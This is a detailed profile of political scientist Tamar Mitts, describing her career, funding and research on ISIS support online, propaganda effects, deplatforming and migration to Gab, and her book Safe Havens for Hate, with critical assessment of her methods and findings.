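# Tamar Mitts: Career and Research on Online Extremism

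## Education, academic posts and research methods

Tamar Mitts is a political scientist at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), a graduate school of public policy in New York. She studies how armed and extremist movements use digital media, and what happens when governments and technology companies try to stop them. In her early papers, she examined why people in Europe and the United States came to support the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014. She later studied how extremist groups move between platforms as companies restrict them, which led to her book *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025). Her Columbia SIPA profile page, *Tamar Mitts*, describes her research more broadly as covering the role of social media in conflict and civil war, the ways violent and nonviolent movements use the internet, and the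 manipulation of media to shape public opinion.

### From military intelligence to Columbia

Mitts worked on terrorism before she studied it as an academic. Her 2021 CV lists her as a counterterrorism research officer in the Israeli military's Directorate of Military Intelligence from 2002 to 2006, with the rank of lieutenant, and as a representative at the Israeli foreign ministry's emergency and crisis management center from 2008 to 2009. The entries do not describe the work. Neither post appears in her 2024 and 2025 CVs, which have no section for jobs outside universities.

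Mitts earned a B.A. in politics at New York University in 2012, winning a prize for the best honors thesis in politics. She then earned an M.A. (2013), an M.Phil. (2015) and a Ph.D. (2017) in political science at Columbia. Her dissertation, *Terrorism, Islamophobia, and Radicalization*, consists of three papers on support for ISIS in the West. She argues that hostility toward Muslims makes isolated people more receptive to ISIS propaganda, and that groups like ISIS know this and carry out attacks partly to provoke such hostility. She developed the first paper into *From Isolation to Radicalization* (2018), her first article in the *American Political Science Review*, one of the discipline's main journals.

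Her first faculty job was as an assistant professor at the University of Michigan's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy, in the 2017–2018 academic year. In 2018 she returned to Columbia as an assistant professor at SIPA. Since 2022 she has also held a courtesy appointment, or secondary affiliation, in Columbia's political science department.

Public records of Mitts's promotions are inconsistent. Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, an interview that SIPA published on May 15, 2025, still called her an assistant professor. Her July 2025 CV gives her rank as associate professor "without tenure", starting that year. By July 2026, the page of Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, where she is affiliated, listed her as an associate professor "with tenure". That page mixes old and new information, describing her book as in progress under an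 earlier title but also reporting a 2026 award for the finished book. If the page is right about her rank, she received tenure between July 2025 and July 2026. SIPA's own profile lists her as "Associate Professor", which fits either rank.

Mitts has also published on subjects other than extremism. In *Effective for Whom?* (2022), she and the political scientist Devorah Manekin argue that nonviolent protest works less well for some ethnic groups than for others, because people who associate a minority with violence tend to see even its peaceful protests as violent and are therefore more willing to support repression. *The Politics of Allyship* (2024), written with Manekin and Yael Zeira, is about protest coalitions that cross ethnic lines and how the wider public regards them. *How the Ultrarich Use Media Ownership as a Political Investment* (2022), written with Guy Grossman and Yotam Margalit,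 is about how owners may invest in news outlets for political return. It uses the case of *Israel Hayom*, a free Israeli daily that the American casino owner Sheldon Adelson launched in 2007. Like her other work, these papers concern how the public comes to see a political group and who shapes that view.

### Affiliations and funders

Mitts belongs to three research institutes at Columbia, including the Data Science Institute and the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. She joined the Data Science Institute when she arrived in 2018 and sat on its search committee for postdoctoral researchers from 2022 to 2025. In 2020 she joined the Saltzman Institute, a center for research on international relations whose researchers have studied the military, political, legal, economic and moral aspects of war.

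SIPA launched the newest of the three, the Institute of Global Politics, in October 2023, and Mitts joined it that year. The institute's *About IGP* describes its work as bringing scholars and practitioners together and developing policy proposals. Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Magazine* (2026) lists Avril Haines, a former US director of national intelligence, and Mike Pompeo, a former secretary of state, among the institute's fellows for 2025–26.

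Mitts's outside funding comes from a think tank, two technology companies and the US Defense Department. According to her 2025 CV, she was principal investigator on a 2021–2022 project for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, under its Partnership for Countering Influence Operations. She received research grants from Facebook's Core Data Science group for 2021–2023 and from Google's CyberNYC program for 2024–2025. The Defense Department grant comes from its Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science at universities, and nominally runs from 2024 to 2027. Mitts holds it with Jacob Shapiro of Princeton and Martin Innes of Cardiff University. According to Columbia SIPA, it supports research on how foreign states' information operations have evolved and how they affect political decisions.

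Columbia has also supported the work with three SIPA faculty research grants, several conference grants and a provost's grant for junior faculty. The CV doesn't list the amount of any grant. Two of the funders, Facebook and Google, have a direct stake in the subject because extremist groups in her research use Facebook and Google's YouTube.

### How the studies turn posts into measurements

Most of the extremism studies follow the same procedure, which begins with collecting posts, usually far more than anyone could read. *Radicalization in the West*, the slides for a talk (Mitts 2019), describes a panel data set on more than 1.6 million Twitter accounts with links to ISIS. It covers 2007 to 2017, follows the same accounts over time, and includes information on location. "Links to ISIS" is a loose criterion, since a person can follow an extremist account out of curiosity or for work, so the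 researcher still has to find out what these people wrote.

Researchers use a text classifier to sort more posts than people can read. People first read a sample of posts and label each one, for example as sympathetic to ISIS or not. A program then finds the words and phrases that best separate the two groups. In logistic regression, a simple version of this method, each word gets a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher checks the program on labeled posts that were not used to train it. If it does well enough, it scores the millions of posts that nobody has read, and the researcher averages those scores by account, town or day.

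How much do the classifier's mistakes matter? It depends on what one does with the numbers. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of sympathetic posts but also wrongly flags 5% of all the others. Then

measured share = 0.05 + 0.85 × true share

If 2% of posts are truly sympathetic, the classifier labels 6.7% as sympathetic, more than three times the true share. If the true share doubles to 4%, the classifier's figure rises by only a quarter, to 8.4%. The direction of the change is still right, which is one reason to trust comparisons between places or dates more than any single percentage.

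However, the comparison is reliable only while the error rates stay the same. If the program wrongly flags 8% of innocent posts in one language and 5% in another, two equally radical towns will appear to differ by about three percentage points. Studies that compare several countries therefore depend heavily on how well the classifier works in each language. Platforms use the same kind of tool to find posts that break their rules, and Mitts told Wang that such classifiers "are never perfect".

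The last step links the measured content to something outside the platform. One paper in *Terrorism, Islamophobia, and Radicalization* matches ISIS sympathizers' online activity in four European countries with the local vote for far-right, anti-Muslim parties. Another compares what people posted about Muslims before and after 36 terrorist attacks.

The remaining paper studies community events that the Obama administration held to build trust with American Muslims. Mitts compared posts from areas that had such events with posts from elsewhere, using a technique called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in the event areas from before to after, then subtracts the change in the other areas over the same period. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country, such as a news story about Syria. The remaining difference is the effect of the events, provided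 that the two sets of areas would otherwise have changed in parallel. No one can observe that directly, and a critic should question this assumption first because officials presumably did not choose the locations at random.

Mitts has also taught these methods at SIPA, in "Data Science and Public Policy" since 2019 and in "Text as Data" since 2020.

Even a very good classifier can only analyze what people choose to make public. People hold views they never post, and they post things they do not believe, to provoke others or to impress a friend. Rising pro-ISIS language may mean that more people support the group, or that existing supporters are posting more forcefully or more often. Matching posts to places is also limited, because a town's far-right vote does not show that any particular Twitter user there ever met with hostility. And once a platform suspends an account, researchers lose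 access to any posts they had not already saved, which probably removes the most extreme material first.

According to *From Isolation to Radicalization* (2019), NSI's summary of a talk Mitts gave that November, she said that social media data miss some offline behavior and that it was still hard to predict when online hate would lead to violence. She saw promise in combining online and offline data. This helps researchers study the causes of radical talk, because they can use offline data on votes and attacks. It helps less with studying the consequences, because very few people who post in support of a violent group ever commit violence, and a study needs a fair number of cases to find a pattern.

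### What counts as extremism

Someone has to define extremist content before a classifier can find it. *Safe Havens for Hate* offers three definitions, which Mitts presents as earlier scholars' approaches, and she discussed two of them with Wang. The broad one covers ideas, beliefs or preferences that "diverge from the views of the majority", while the narrower one ties extremism to calls for physical harm against people or property.

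Wang raised the objection that the broad definition could make any minority opinion extremist, and so invite a tyranny of the majority over what people may post. Mitts replied that governments and technology companies often do think of extremism this way when they decide what is harmful, and that the book aims to explain their behavior. She uses the definition to study them and does not necessarily endorse it. She conceded that when the people who decide what stays online side with the majority, they may well punish minority views, and she called this a central tension in the book. She added that, in practice, governments most often invoke the definition about physical harm.

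This seems a fair but partial answer, since one can study how officials use a word without agreeing with them. In practice, however, a researcher who relies on governments and platforms to say who is extremist also takes on their mistakes. The problem is smallest for groups like ISIS, which fit both definitions, and grows with movements that are hateful or merely unpopular but do not call for violence. The book covers more than a hundred militant and hate organizations, so the second kind of case cannot be ignored. For most of the research, a workable definition of online extremism is online activity by groups or people who promote violence or hatred.

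Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support an extremist cause or its use of violence. Programs for countering violent extremism (CVE), such as the Obama-era events, try to prevent radicalization through community work instead of arrests or force.

Content moderation consists of the rules a platform sets for what users may post and the removals, suspensions and reduced visibility that enforce them. Its harshest form is deplatforming, a ban on a person or group. When banned users move to another site, researchers call this platform migration. A safe haven is a site whose looser moderation lets them keep organizing and recruiting. Mitts calls a group's ability to stay active online despite moderation its digital resilience. She calls a platform's strictness its moderation threshold, and measures it by counting the categories of content the platform prohibits. She uses the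 term convergence when several platforms adopt similar rules.

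## Studies of radicalization and propaganda, 2016–2022

Between 2018 and 2022, Mitts published four studies that use large collections of text as evidence about political violence. Three rely on Twitter data about ISIS and its followers, and the fourth is about Israeli books. In the Twitter studies, she examines why people voice support for ISIS, how they react when officials try to discourage them, and which kinds of propaganda win them over.

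### Anti-Muslim hostility and support for ISIS

In *From Isolation to Radicalization*, which appeared online in November 2018 and in print the next year, Mitts tested whether people in more anti-Muslim parts of Europe showed more support for ISIS. She chose France, the United Kingdom, Germany and Belgium, the European countries with the highest share of Western foreign fighters (people who traveled to Syria and Iraq to join the group). In 2018 she won the Patricia Weitsman Award, a prize for graduate research in international security.

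Mitts started with accounts that openly belonged to the ISIS network. Several anti-ISIS hacking groups were publishing lists of these accounts so that Twitter would suspend them. From December 2015 to January 2017, she ran a program that monitored the lists and copied each account's profile, tweets and followers before the account disappeared. She collected data on about 15,000 activists and their 1.6 million followers worldwide. Of these, 175,015 (854 activists and 174,161 followers) appeared to be in the four countries.

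Only 26% of the users had turned on location tagging, and 37% had written a location in their profiles. Mitts estimated where the rest lived from their friendships, since people often connect online with people they already know offline. Her algorithm placed users near friends whose locations were known. She ran it for three rounds, using the locations estimated in each round to place more users in the next. The estimates contained errors, but she found no systematic relationship between the errors and the far-right vote. Such errors are more likely to obscure a real pattern than to create a false one.

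She then assigned each user to an electoral constituency and measured hostility by the local vote share of far-right parties, such as France's Front National and the UK Independence Party (UKIP). Survey data showed that these parties' voters were more likely to want to keep Muslims out of the country, after she accounted for age, education, income and religion. The vote share ranged from zero to 54% across users and averaged 13%.

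People vote for far-right parties for other reasons too, and UKIP's main cause was leaving the European Union. So for the United Kingdom, Mitts added a more direct measure based on police records of public order offenses, which closely track religious hate crimes. A one-unit rise in that measure was associated with 10–11% more pro-ISIS tweets per user. The link between far-right voting and pro-ISIS tweets was also stronger where hate crimes were more common.

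Mitts based some of her measures of support for ISIS on account data: whether the hackers had flagged a user as an activist, whether Twitter had suspended the user, and how many ISIS accounts the user followed. For the others, she trained text classifiers on tweets that nearly a thousand paid coders had labeled by hand. Three people labeled each tweet, and she kept a label only if at least two agreed.

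The table shows her main estimates of what changes when the far-right vote is one percentage point higher. They control for country, population, unemployment and the local share of foreigners.

| Measure of support | Change per point of far-right vote | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as an ISIS activist | 3 more per 10,000 users | Yes |
| In the top 1% of posters of radical content | 2.5 more per 10,000 users | Yes |
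| Suspended by Twitter | 1 more per 10,000 users | No |
| ISIS accounts followed | 0.09 more per user | No |
| Tweets sympathizing with ISIS | 0.05 more per user | Yes |

About 49 in every 10,000 users were flagged activists, so three more per 10,000 is a rise of 6%. Mitts also reports increases of up to 10,000 pro-ISIS tweets across the sample, or about one extra tweet for every eleven users. These regressions explain less than 1% of the variation between users, so the local far-right vote is a very weak predictor of any one person's behavior.

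Mitts says that the main estimates cannot show whether hostility causes support for ISIS. Unemployment, for instance, might push some people toward the far right and others toward ISIS. But the results barely changed when she compared users in areas with similar unemployment, population and shares of foreigners. The influence could also run the other way, if the presence of local jihadists drives their neighbors to the far right.

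To get closer to an answer, she tested whether pro-ISIS posting rose more in far-right areas in the three days after sudden events: the Paris attacks of November 2015, the Brussels attacks of March 2016, a major ISIS video of June 2014, and marches in February 2016 by PEGIDA, an anti-Islam movement. Overall, posting did rise more in those areas, but not on every measure. After the two attacks, the difference was clear for all ISIS-related topics combined, but weak or absent for outright sympathy. After the video, it was clear only for sympathy.

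The PEGIDA marches are the most direct test, because they were the only one of the four events that was a display of hostility toward Muslims. For the marches, Mitts found a significant difference only after she added anti-Western tweets to the measure, and she accepts that such tweets often express legitimate grievances about foreign policy. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pro-ISIS posting is more common in hostile places, but the evidence that hostility causes it is suggestive at best.

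The event studies also leave open the possibility that far-right areas contain more people who follow ISIS accounts out of alarm. Mitts notes that the followers included curious citizens and accounts that opposed ISIS, and Twitter profiles do not record religion. Her categories are also broad. One of her examples of a tweet about life under ISIS is about an Al Jazeera report from Raqqa, and her combined measure of radical content includes tweets about the Syrian war. In the United Kingdom, pro-ISIS posting was lower where Muslims were a larger share of the population. Mitts takes this as evidence against the idea that Muslim areas are prone to radicalization, but one would also expect it if many of the people posting about ISIS were not Muslims. Alarm is a weaker explanation for the flagged activists, who were also more common in far-right areas.

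The classifiers may add to the problem. Mitts reports accuracy above 95%, but she measured it on the same posts she used to train the models, after rebalancing those posts so that half belonged to the target category. Such posts were rare in the full data, so false positives could inflate the counts.

### Right-wing content in Israeli books

Mitts's next study, a research note published in *International Organization* in 2019, examined whether popular media help sustain right-wing ideas in Israel. Other scholars had attributed the strength of the Israeli right to terrorism's effect on citizens' attitudes, but this did not explain why right-wing ideas stay popular long after the violence subsides. Mitts used text analysis on more than 70,000 published books and found that content related to the political right increased after periods of terrorism, and that this change became more pronounced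 over the years. The main difficulty is that publishers also respond to readers. If Israelis had already moved to the right for other reasons, the books may reflect that change and do little to sustain it.

### Community events and self-censorship

Mitts used Twitter data again in *Countering Violent Extremism and Radical Rhetoric* (2021, in print 2022), which examines whether ISIS sympathizers became less radical after Obama-era meetings with American Muslim communities were held nearby. She took information on the meetings from newsletters of the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, then used difference-in-differences to compare sympathizers near the meetings with those elsewhere.

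Sympathizers near the program's events posted less support for ISIS afterward. But they also changed their screen names and profile pictures, and encouraged their followers to move to Telegram, a messaging app where the public could not see what they wrote. Mitts concludes that they were trying to avoid detection and that the program had not persuaded them.

The move to Telegram is the best evidence for her reading, since someone who has lost interest in ISIS has little reason to tell others where to find it. But the results describe groups, not individuals. Some people may have gone quiet because they had changed their minds, while others did so because they were afraid or had moved to Telegram. Silence also has some value, because a frightened sympathizer probably recruits fewer people in public. The study is good evidence that a drop in posts does not prove deradicalization, but it does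 not show that the events changed nobody's mind.

A rival explanation is that sympathizers were leaving Twitter anyway. George Washington University's Program on Extremism attributed the decline in English-language ISIS activity on Twitter to the platform's suspensions and the group's shift toward encrypted apps. Mitts's comparison would not account for this decline if Twitter or the police happened to focus on the places where officials held events. Mitts also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, and tried alternative comparison groups.

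### Which propaganda attracted followers

Mitts's fourth study, *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (2022), examined the propaganda ISIS released in 2015 and 2016 and how the group's Twitter followers reacted. She wrote it with Gregoire Phillips and Barbara Walter of the University of California San Diego. Phillips's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (2022), includes an earlier version as a chapter, with detailed methods and estimates.

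According to the dissertation version, the team gathered 1,557 releases from an online archive of jihadist material and kept the video and audio files, about 90% of the total. They classified the words and the pictures separately. To classify the words, they transcribed the Arabic speech with software, and Arabic speakers labeled 400 of the transcripts by theme, such as grievances against the West, religious ideology, the material benefits of life under ISIS, and comradeship. The team trained models on these labels to classify the remaining releases, and research assistants corrected the errors.

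To analyze the images, the researchers used Amazon's image-recognition software, which names the objects in each frame of a video. It found 1,965 kinds of object in 1,072 videos. The researchers judged that 76 of these indicated violence or militancy, and sorted them into artillery and air strikes, ruins, soldiers, and violence against people. The last group included knives, chains and injuries. This is a cheap way to code so many videos, but it is crude, because a knife can appear in a video without anyone getting hurt.

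The team then searched Twitter for the titles of the releases and traced 34% of the propaganda. They counted a user as exposed if the user followed an account that shared the release. They matched exposed users with others who had expressed similar sympathy for ISIS in the previous week but did not follow that account, and compared how the two groups' tweets changed from the day before to the day after. In *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members*, an article in Columbia's alumni magazine, Craig (2019) put the scale at about 26,000 recruitment messages and more than 200,000 followers.

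Across all releases, exposure raised pro-ISIS posting by about 2.5%. The increase was much larger for some themes, at about 11% for content about grievances, about 9% for public services and family life, and more than 13% for comradeship among soldiers.

Scenes of violence against people sharply reduced support, while scenes of soldiers and artillery increased it. Support also fell when a video combined an otherwise attractive message with many violent scenes. Mitts told Fortune (2019) that this was "the most interesting and unexpected result". The effect seemed to last, because followers who had already seen a lot of brutality no longer responded to the nonviolent themes.

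The most committed supporters, however, posted more in favor of ISIS after violent videos. These were the top quarter of followers by prior support. Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because it would have lowered support among strong supporters and raised it among weak ones. The pattern may explain why ISIS kept making violent videos that put off most of its audience, because the videos could help it find the people most willing to fight. Even so, Phillips estimates that only about one in three ISIS videos featured extreme violence.

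A weakness of the study is that people who follow an account may not watch its videos. Twitter made this worse in February 2016, when it began choosing which tweets to show people instead of listing the newest first. The team found strong differences between exposed and unexposed users before the switch and little difference after it. They argue that the new system spread propaganda to the comparison group too. This is plausible, but the findings then depend mostly on the first 13 months of a two-year study.

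Evidence from Afghanistan supports the central result. Violent Islamic State videos and radio broadcasts damaged the group's reputation there, while videos promoting its ability to run institutions improved it. The evidence is about the opinions of ordinary Afghans, so it does not depend on what the group's followers chose to tweet.

### Posts as evidence of radicalization

In *From Isolation to Radicalization*, Mitts argues that tweets are a plausible proxy for radicalization. Countries with more pro-ISIS activity on Twitter also had more foreign fighters. She also looked at more than a hundred people whom US prosecutors had charged with supporting ISIS or plotting attacks for it. About 62% had used social media while radicalizing, and 86% of those had expressed their support in public posts.

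Together, these figures mean that only about 53% of the accused had posted support publicly, so someone reading public posts would have missed nearly half of them. They also cover only people who had already acted, so they cannot measure how many people who post such support go on to act. Mitts does not claim that they do. She limits both this study and the propaganda study to people who already followed ISIS, and does not examine what first drew them in or what leads a few of them to violence.

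The more serious challenge comes from her own work on community events. If sympathizers hide their views when they feel watched, a fall in pro-ISIS posts can reflect either caution or a change of belief. The same is true in the propaganda study, where a casual supporter who sees an execution video may be disgusted, or may just think it unwise to praise ISIS in public that day. A change within a day is more likely to be a reaction than a new belief, and Mitts herself describes radicalization as usually slow. The Twitter studies are strongest as evidence about what people are willing to say in public, which still matters because ISIS recruited partly through public support.

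Twitter was removing ISIS accounts throughout this period, which also affected what people could say in public. The GWU Program on Extremism found that most of the English-language accounts it studied lasted fewer than 50 days. In her first study, Mitts counted suspension as a sign of radicalization, although it also depends on whom the company noticed and chose to remove. If Twitter acted faster after a gruesome video than after one about family life, its removals would explain some of the apparent fall in support. Mitts worked around the suspensions by saving data before it disappeared. She did not yet study how platforms decide what to remove or what extremist groups do after losing their accounts.

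## Account bans, migration and Safe Havens for Hate, 2021–2026

In her study of the Obama-era community events, Mitts had seen ISIS sympathizers urge their followers to leave Twitter for Telegram. Her next project examined such moves and led to a book. It appears as *The New Counterterrorism: Tech and Security in the Digital Age* in her April 2021 CV and as *Moderating Extremism: The Challenge of Combating Online Harms* in a later biography from the Saltzman Institute. Princeton University Press published it in March 2025 as *Safe Havens for Hate: The Challenge of Moderating Online Extremism*.

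Mitts's research questions changed along with the titles. In the ISIS studies, she had mostly asked what drew an audience to extremists. According to the Saltzman Institute, the book project examines what makes extremist actors "resilient to content moderation". To answer that, she needed data on what companies prohibit and remove, as well as what extremists post.

### Banned Twitter users on Gab

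Gab is a social network that removes almost nothing and is popular with the American far right. In the working paper *Banned* (2021), Mitts asked whether people became more hateful on Gab after Twitter suspended them. She collected posts from 93,004 Gab users and searched Twitter for the same screen names, which gave her 30,444 people with accounts on both sites. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021. She studied the 745 who were also posting on Gab in those months.

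Research assistants labeled about 124,000 posts, which Mitts used to train classifiers for hatred of several groups and support for white supremacy. She combined the scores into an index from 0 to 10. In the 90 days after a ban, suspended users scored about 17% higher on Gab than they had before.

But Gab as a whole was becoming more hateful in this period, which included the 2020 election and the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Users whom Twitter had not suspended also scored about 11% higher. Subtracting their increase leaves an effect of roughly 10% after 30 days and 6% after 90, though the 90-day estimate is not statistically significant. When Mitts compared suspended users only with people who had been about as hateful on Gab beforehand, the effect was larger, at about 17% after 30 days and 11% after 90, though the latter is only weakly significant.

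The effect is probably real but modest, and the timing of the bans could inflate the estimate. Twitter's suspensions peaked in late September 2020, when it targeted followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, and again just after the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021. Users who kept their accounts had no suspension date, so Mitts assigned them random ones. Unless those dates clustered at the same times, the "after" period began in the days following the attack for more of the suspended users than the others, and the comparison would not fully remove the general surge in hatred then.

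In a June 2022 *Washington Post* article, *When Twitter Suspends Users, Their Views Get More Extreme*, Mitts and her Columbia colleague Jack Snyder reported that 762 users posted more than three times as much hate speech on Gab after Twitter suspended them. They were also more than twice as likely to voice frustration with moderation and anger at Twitter. Similar users who kept their Twitter accounts did not change what they posted.

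In the working paper, Mitts averaged the hatefulness of each person's posts, while in the article she and Snyder counted hateful posts. People who lose access to Twitter will probably write more on Gab about everything, so some of the threefold increase may be posts they would otherwise have written on Twitter. The smaller rise in the average is better evidence that people's tone changed.

### Two studies of what removals do elsewhere

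Mitts published two further studies of removals before the book. *Removal of Anti-Vaccine Content Impacts Social Media Discourse* (Mitts, Pisharody and Shapiro, 2022) followed 160 Facebook groups that discussed COVID-19 vaccines and recorded which ones disappeared between April and September 2021. In the month after a removal, Twitter users who had cited the removed group used 10–33% more anti-vaccine keywords than those who had cited a surviving one. The groups did not promote violence or hatred, so the study suggests that spillover between platforms is not limited to extremist content.

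The other study is about the bans that followed the Capitol attack, when Facebook removed over 20,000 groups and pages and Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts. In *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (2023), Buntain, Innes, Mitts and Shapiro used a 10% sample of all tweets, 279 million Reddit submissions and 17.5 million Gab posts.

Posts on Gab rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the attack to about 129,000 a day in the month after, and were still at 74,000 a day in April. Links to Gab became more common on Twitter and Reddit, and more people searched for it on Google. Parler, another network popular with Trump supporters, declined, possibly because Amazon stopped hosting it on January 10. Many users told their Facebook followers in advance where they were moving.

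Hate speech on Gab rose and stayed high for months. On Twitter, the share of posts with hate terms rose from 6.9% by more than half in the week of the attack, then fell to a level not significantly different from December's, although anti-Black, anti-Muslim, anti-LGBT and anti-women terms stayed 10–15% more common. Reddit had a smaller spike and returned to normal. At least by this measure, the bans did not noticeably reduce hate speech on the mainstream sites.

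Buntain and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of the bans on these figures, since so much else in American politics changed that week. They also can't tell whether Gab's existing users became more hateful or hateful people joined. Their count of posts with hate terms includes those that quote a slur to condemn it.

The Gab classifier was also weak. Only 44% of the posts it flagged were hateful according to the human coders, and it found only 48% of the posts they had labeled hateful. In *Banned*, Mitts had reported scores above 90% on both measures for classifiers trained on what appears to be the same set of posts. The 2023 team argues that the error rate was steady, but their test covers October 2019 to June 2020, before any of the events in question. They also found a similar rise with a separate Google tool for detecting toxic language, which is more reassuring.

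Other researchers have found clearer benefits from the same bans. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 Twitter users and reported their finding in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. However, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, which used data from 112,705 people, found that Gab and the video site Rumble prospered after Parler went offline.

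A ban can shrink a message's mainstream audience while its most committed followers carry on elsewhere. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its ban and about 12,000 on Gab afterward. Buntain told PsyPost that nobody should read his team's research as showing that content moderation is wrong.

### The argument of the book

In *Safe Havens for Hate*, Mitts tries to explain why groups end up on some platforms and not others. She starts with government regulators, who concentrate on the largest platforms, which have the most users and the most money to spend on compliance. Smaller platforms face less pressure. Telegram, for example, has stayed just below the size at which the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties. As a result, some platforms allow posts that others ban.

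Extremist groups then choose among these platforms. One might expect them to go wherever the rules are loosest, but a site with no rules and few users is not much use to a group that wants recruits. Mitts argues that they look for the best combination of tolerance and reach. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, multiplies a platform's reach by the chance that a group's content survives there:

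| Platform | Reach | Chance of survival | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and strict | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Medium-sized and looser | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Small, with almost no rules | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |

The medium-sized platform is by far the group's best option. If it adopts the large platform's rules and the chance of survival there falls to 0.1, its value drops to 4, and the best option becomes the large platform, worth 10. Convergence between these two platforms therefore cuts the value of the group's best option by more than half, even though the small platform has changed nothing.

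Mitts also argues that many banned users feel a company has treated them unfairly and take that grievance to a platform with looser moderation. Recruiters there can present the ban as proof that the movement was right about its enemies. The safe haven therefore gives a group an angry audience as well as somewhere to post.

Groups still post on the big platforms, but they use a milder version of their message there and keep the explicit version for places that tolerate it. QAnon followers on Twitter, for instance, adopted the language of child protection. A softer message is more likely to survive where the reach is greatest, but it conveys less of what the group believes. Mitts told Wang that groups with very different ideologies, cultures and regions adapt in much the same way. She takes this as a sign that the cause is how companies and governments run the internet, rather than anything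 particular to the groups.

That is a reasonable inference, but groups could also behave similarly because they copy each other, or because any organization that loses accounts will probably think of opening new ones elsewhere. Her theory predicts similar behavior, but so do these simpler explanations. Its more distinctive prediction is that groups should prefer medium-sized, moderately tolerant platforms to small, very tolerant ones.

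### The evidence, and what convergence did

Mitts tests the argument with data on 114 militant and hate organizations across 67 platforms, according to *Whack-a-Mole No More*, Olaizola Rosenblat's (2025) review for the national security site Lawfare. She adds case studies of the Islamic State, the Taliban, QAnon and the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. The Proud Boys had about 50,000 Facebook followers by the time the company began removing their pages in 2018, according to Kirkus Reviews, which takes the figure from the book.

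Mitts returns to Twitter and Gab for the claim about grievances. In *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, Stabile (2025) reports Mitts's finding that suspended Twitter users on Gab became significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with content from the Oath Keepers, an American militia group. Engaging with the group's content is closer to recruitment than posting hateful content is, because it involves contact with an organization, but it doesn't show that anyone joined.

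The finding may also not apply to everyone Twitter bans. In *Banned* and the *Washington Post* article, the suspended users already had Gab accounts, so they had shown an interest in the alternative before they needed it. Someone with no such account might just give up. GEIS, a University of Maryland research group led by Buntain, similarly notes that earlier research on the January 2021 bans mostly relied on either aggregate data or users already active on alternative platforms. There is some evidence that many banned users do go to Gab. Buntain and colleagues cite an estimate that, in one study, the holders of 59% of suspended Twitter accounts and 76% of suspended Reddit accounts had created accounts there.

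The results on convergence are mixed. Where several platforms adopted similarly strict rules, organizations were more likely to lose their official accounts, but their material kept circulating through unofficial ones. Researchers can find and count official accounts more easily than supporters' accounts that don't carry the group's name. A fall in official accounts could therefore overstate the damage to a group, much as a fall in pro-ISIS posts overstated the success of the community events. Losing an official account still harms a group, because followers can no longer be sure who speaks for it.

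In *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*, a March 2025 essay for *TIME*, Mitts refers to "analyses of 60 platforms", not 67, when describing the convergence results. She doesn't explain the difference. She may have rounded the number or had usable rules for only 60 platforms. The difference matters little unless the missing seven were unusual.

### How well the argument holds up

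Olaizola Rosenblat, who works on technology and law at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the book for showing that migration follows a pattern. She objects most strongly to the moderation threshold, which counts written rules, because a company can prohibit a lot and enforce very little of it. Extremists presumably care about what happens to their accounts, regardless of the written rules. Mitts concedes elsewhere in the book that enforcement often differs from policy.

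I think this objection is right, but how much it matters depends on the kind of error. If some platforms are stricter than their rules suggest and others are laxer, more or less at random, the true link between strictness and migration is probably stronger than the one Mitts measured. The problem is worse if large companies write long lists of prohibitions because they have lawyers and critics, regardless of what they enforce. The count of prohibitions would then partly measure size and public scrutiny, making it harder to separate strictness from size, the two sides of her trade-off.

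Olaizola Rosenblat also points out that the list of platforms omits WhatsApp, as well as gaming platforms, where strangers can talk by voice. The omission is understandable because private conversations are hard to study from outside, but a group that disappears from public sites may have moved to these platforms. She adds that groups want more than reach. Privacy and encryption also mattered when the Islamic State moved from Twitter to Telegram, as Mitts notes in that case study.

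Some platforms don't fit the trade-off. Under Elon Musk, X (formerly Twitter) has both a huge audience and fairly loose moderation, and Telegram combines large scale with limited regulation. In the illustration above, a large platform that raised the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.6 would be worth 60, far more than any other. Groups would still choose in the way Mitts describes, but the assumption that the biggest platforms will be the strict ones fails, and so does the idea that safe havens lie mainly outside the mainstream.

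Recent evidence is consistent with this. Straight Arrow News' *Which social media platforms act as 'superspreaders' of hate speech?* describes a report on the far-right identitarian movement by GPAHE, a group that monitors extremism. GPAHE found that the movement's online following had grown by 70%, or more than 3 million followers, in three years, and blamed weaker moderation. The estimate comes from an advocacy group and doesn't separate the effect of moderation from other possible causes.

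Stabile, a researcher of white supremacist violence, adds that small platforms are not always havens. In late 2022 the small messaging app TamTam removed more than a dozen channels tied to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, after the network's users began arriving from Telegram. Stabile suggests studying whether close monitoring and public pressure led to the removals. He also doubts Mitts's view that technology companies are driven mainly by profit, since Musk was then advising the US president and had political reasons for his choices at X.

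Mitts does not appear to have published a reply to Olaizola Rosenblat. She had already addressed some of these points, but her remarks do not fix the problems with the measure itself. In the *TIME* essay, five months before the review, she wrote that X had cut its safety teams and reinstated banned extremist accounts, and that Meta had loosened its hate speech rules. She argued that these changes gave extremists their mainstream audience back. In May 2025 she told Wang that platforms need better tools and that someone has to make sure they use them, which accepts the difference between rules and enforcement.

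Olaizola Rosenblat also asks whether strict rules everywhere would make people who already distrust the authorities even angrier, which is still unclear. The Gab research gives some reason to worry, because suspended users complained much more about censorship. But those users could go to Gab and find sympathetic people to complain to, so it is hard to know from this research what they would have done without it.

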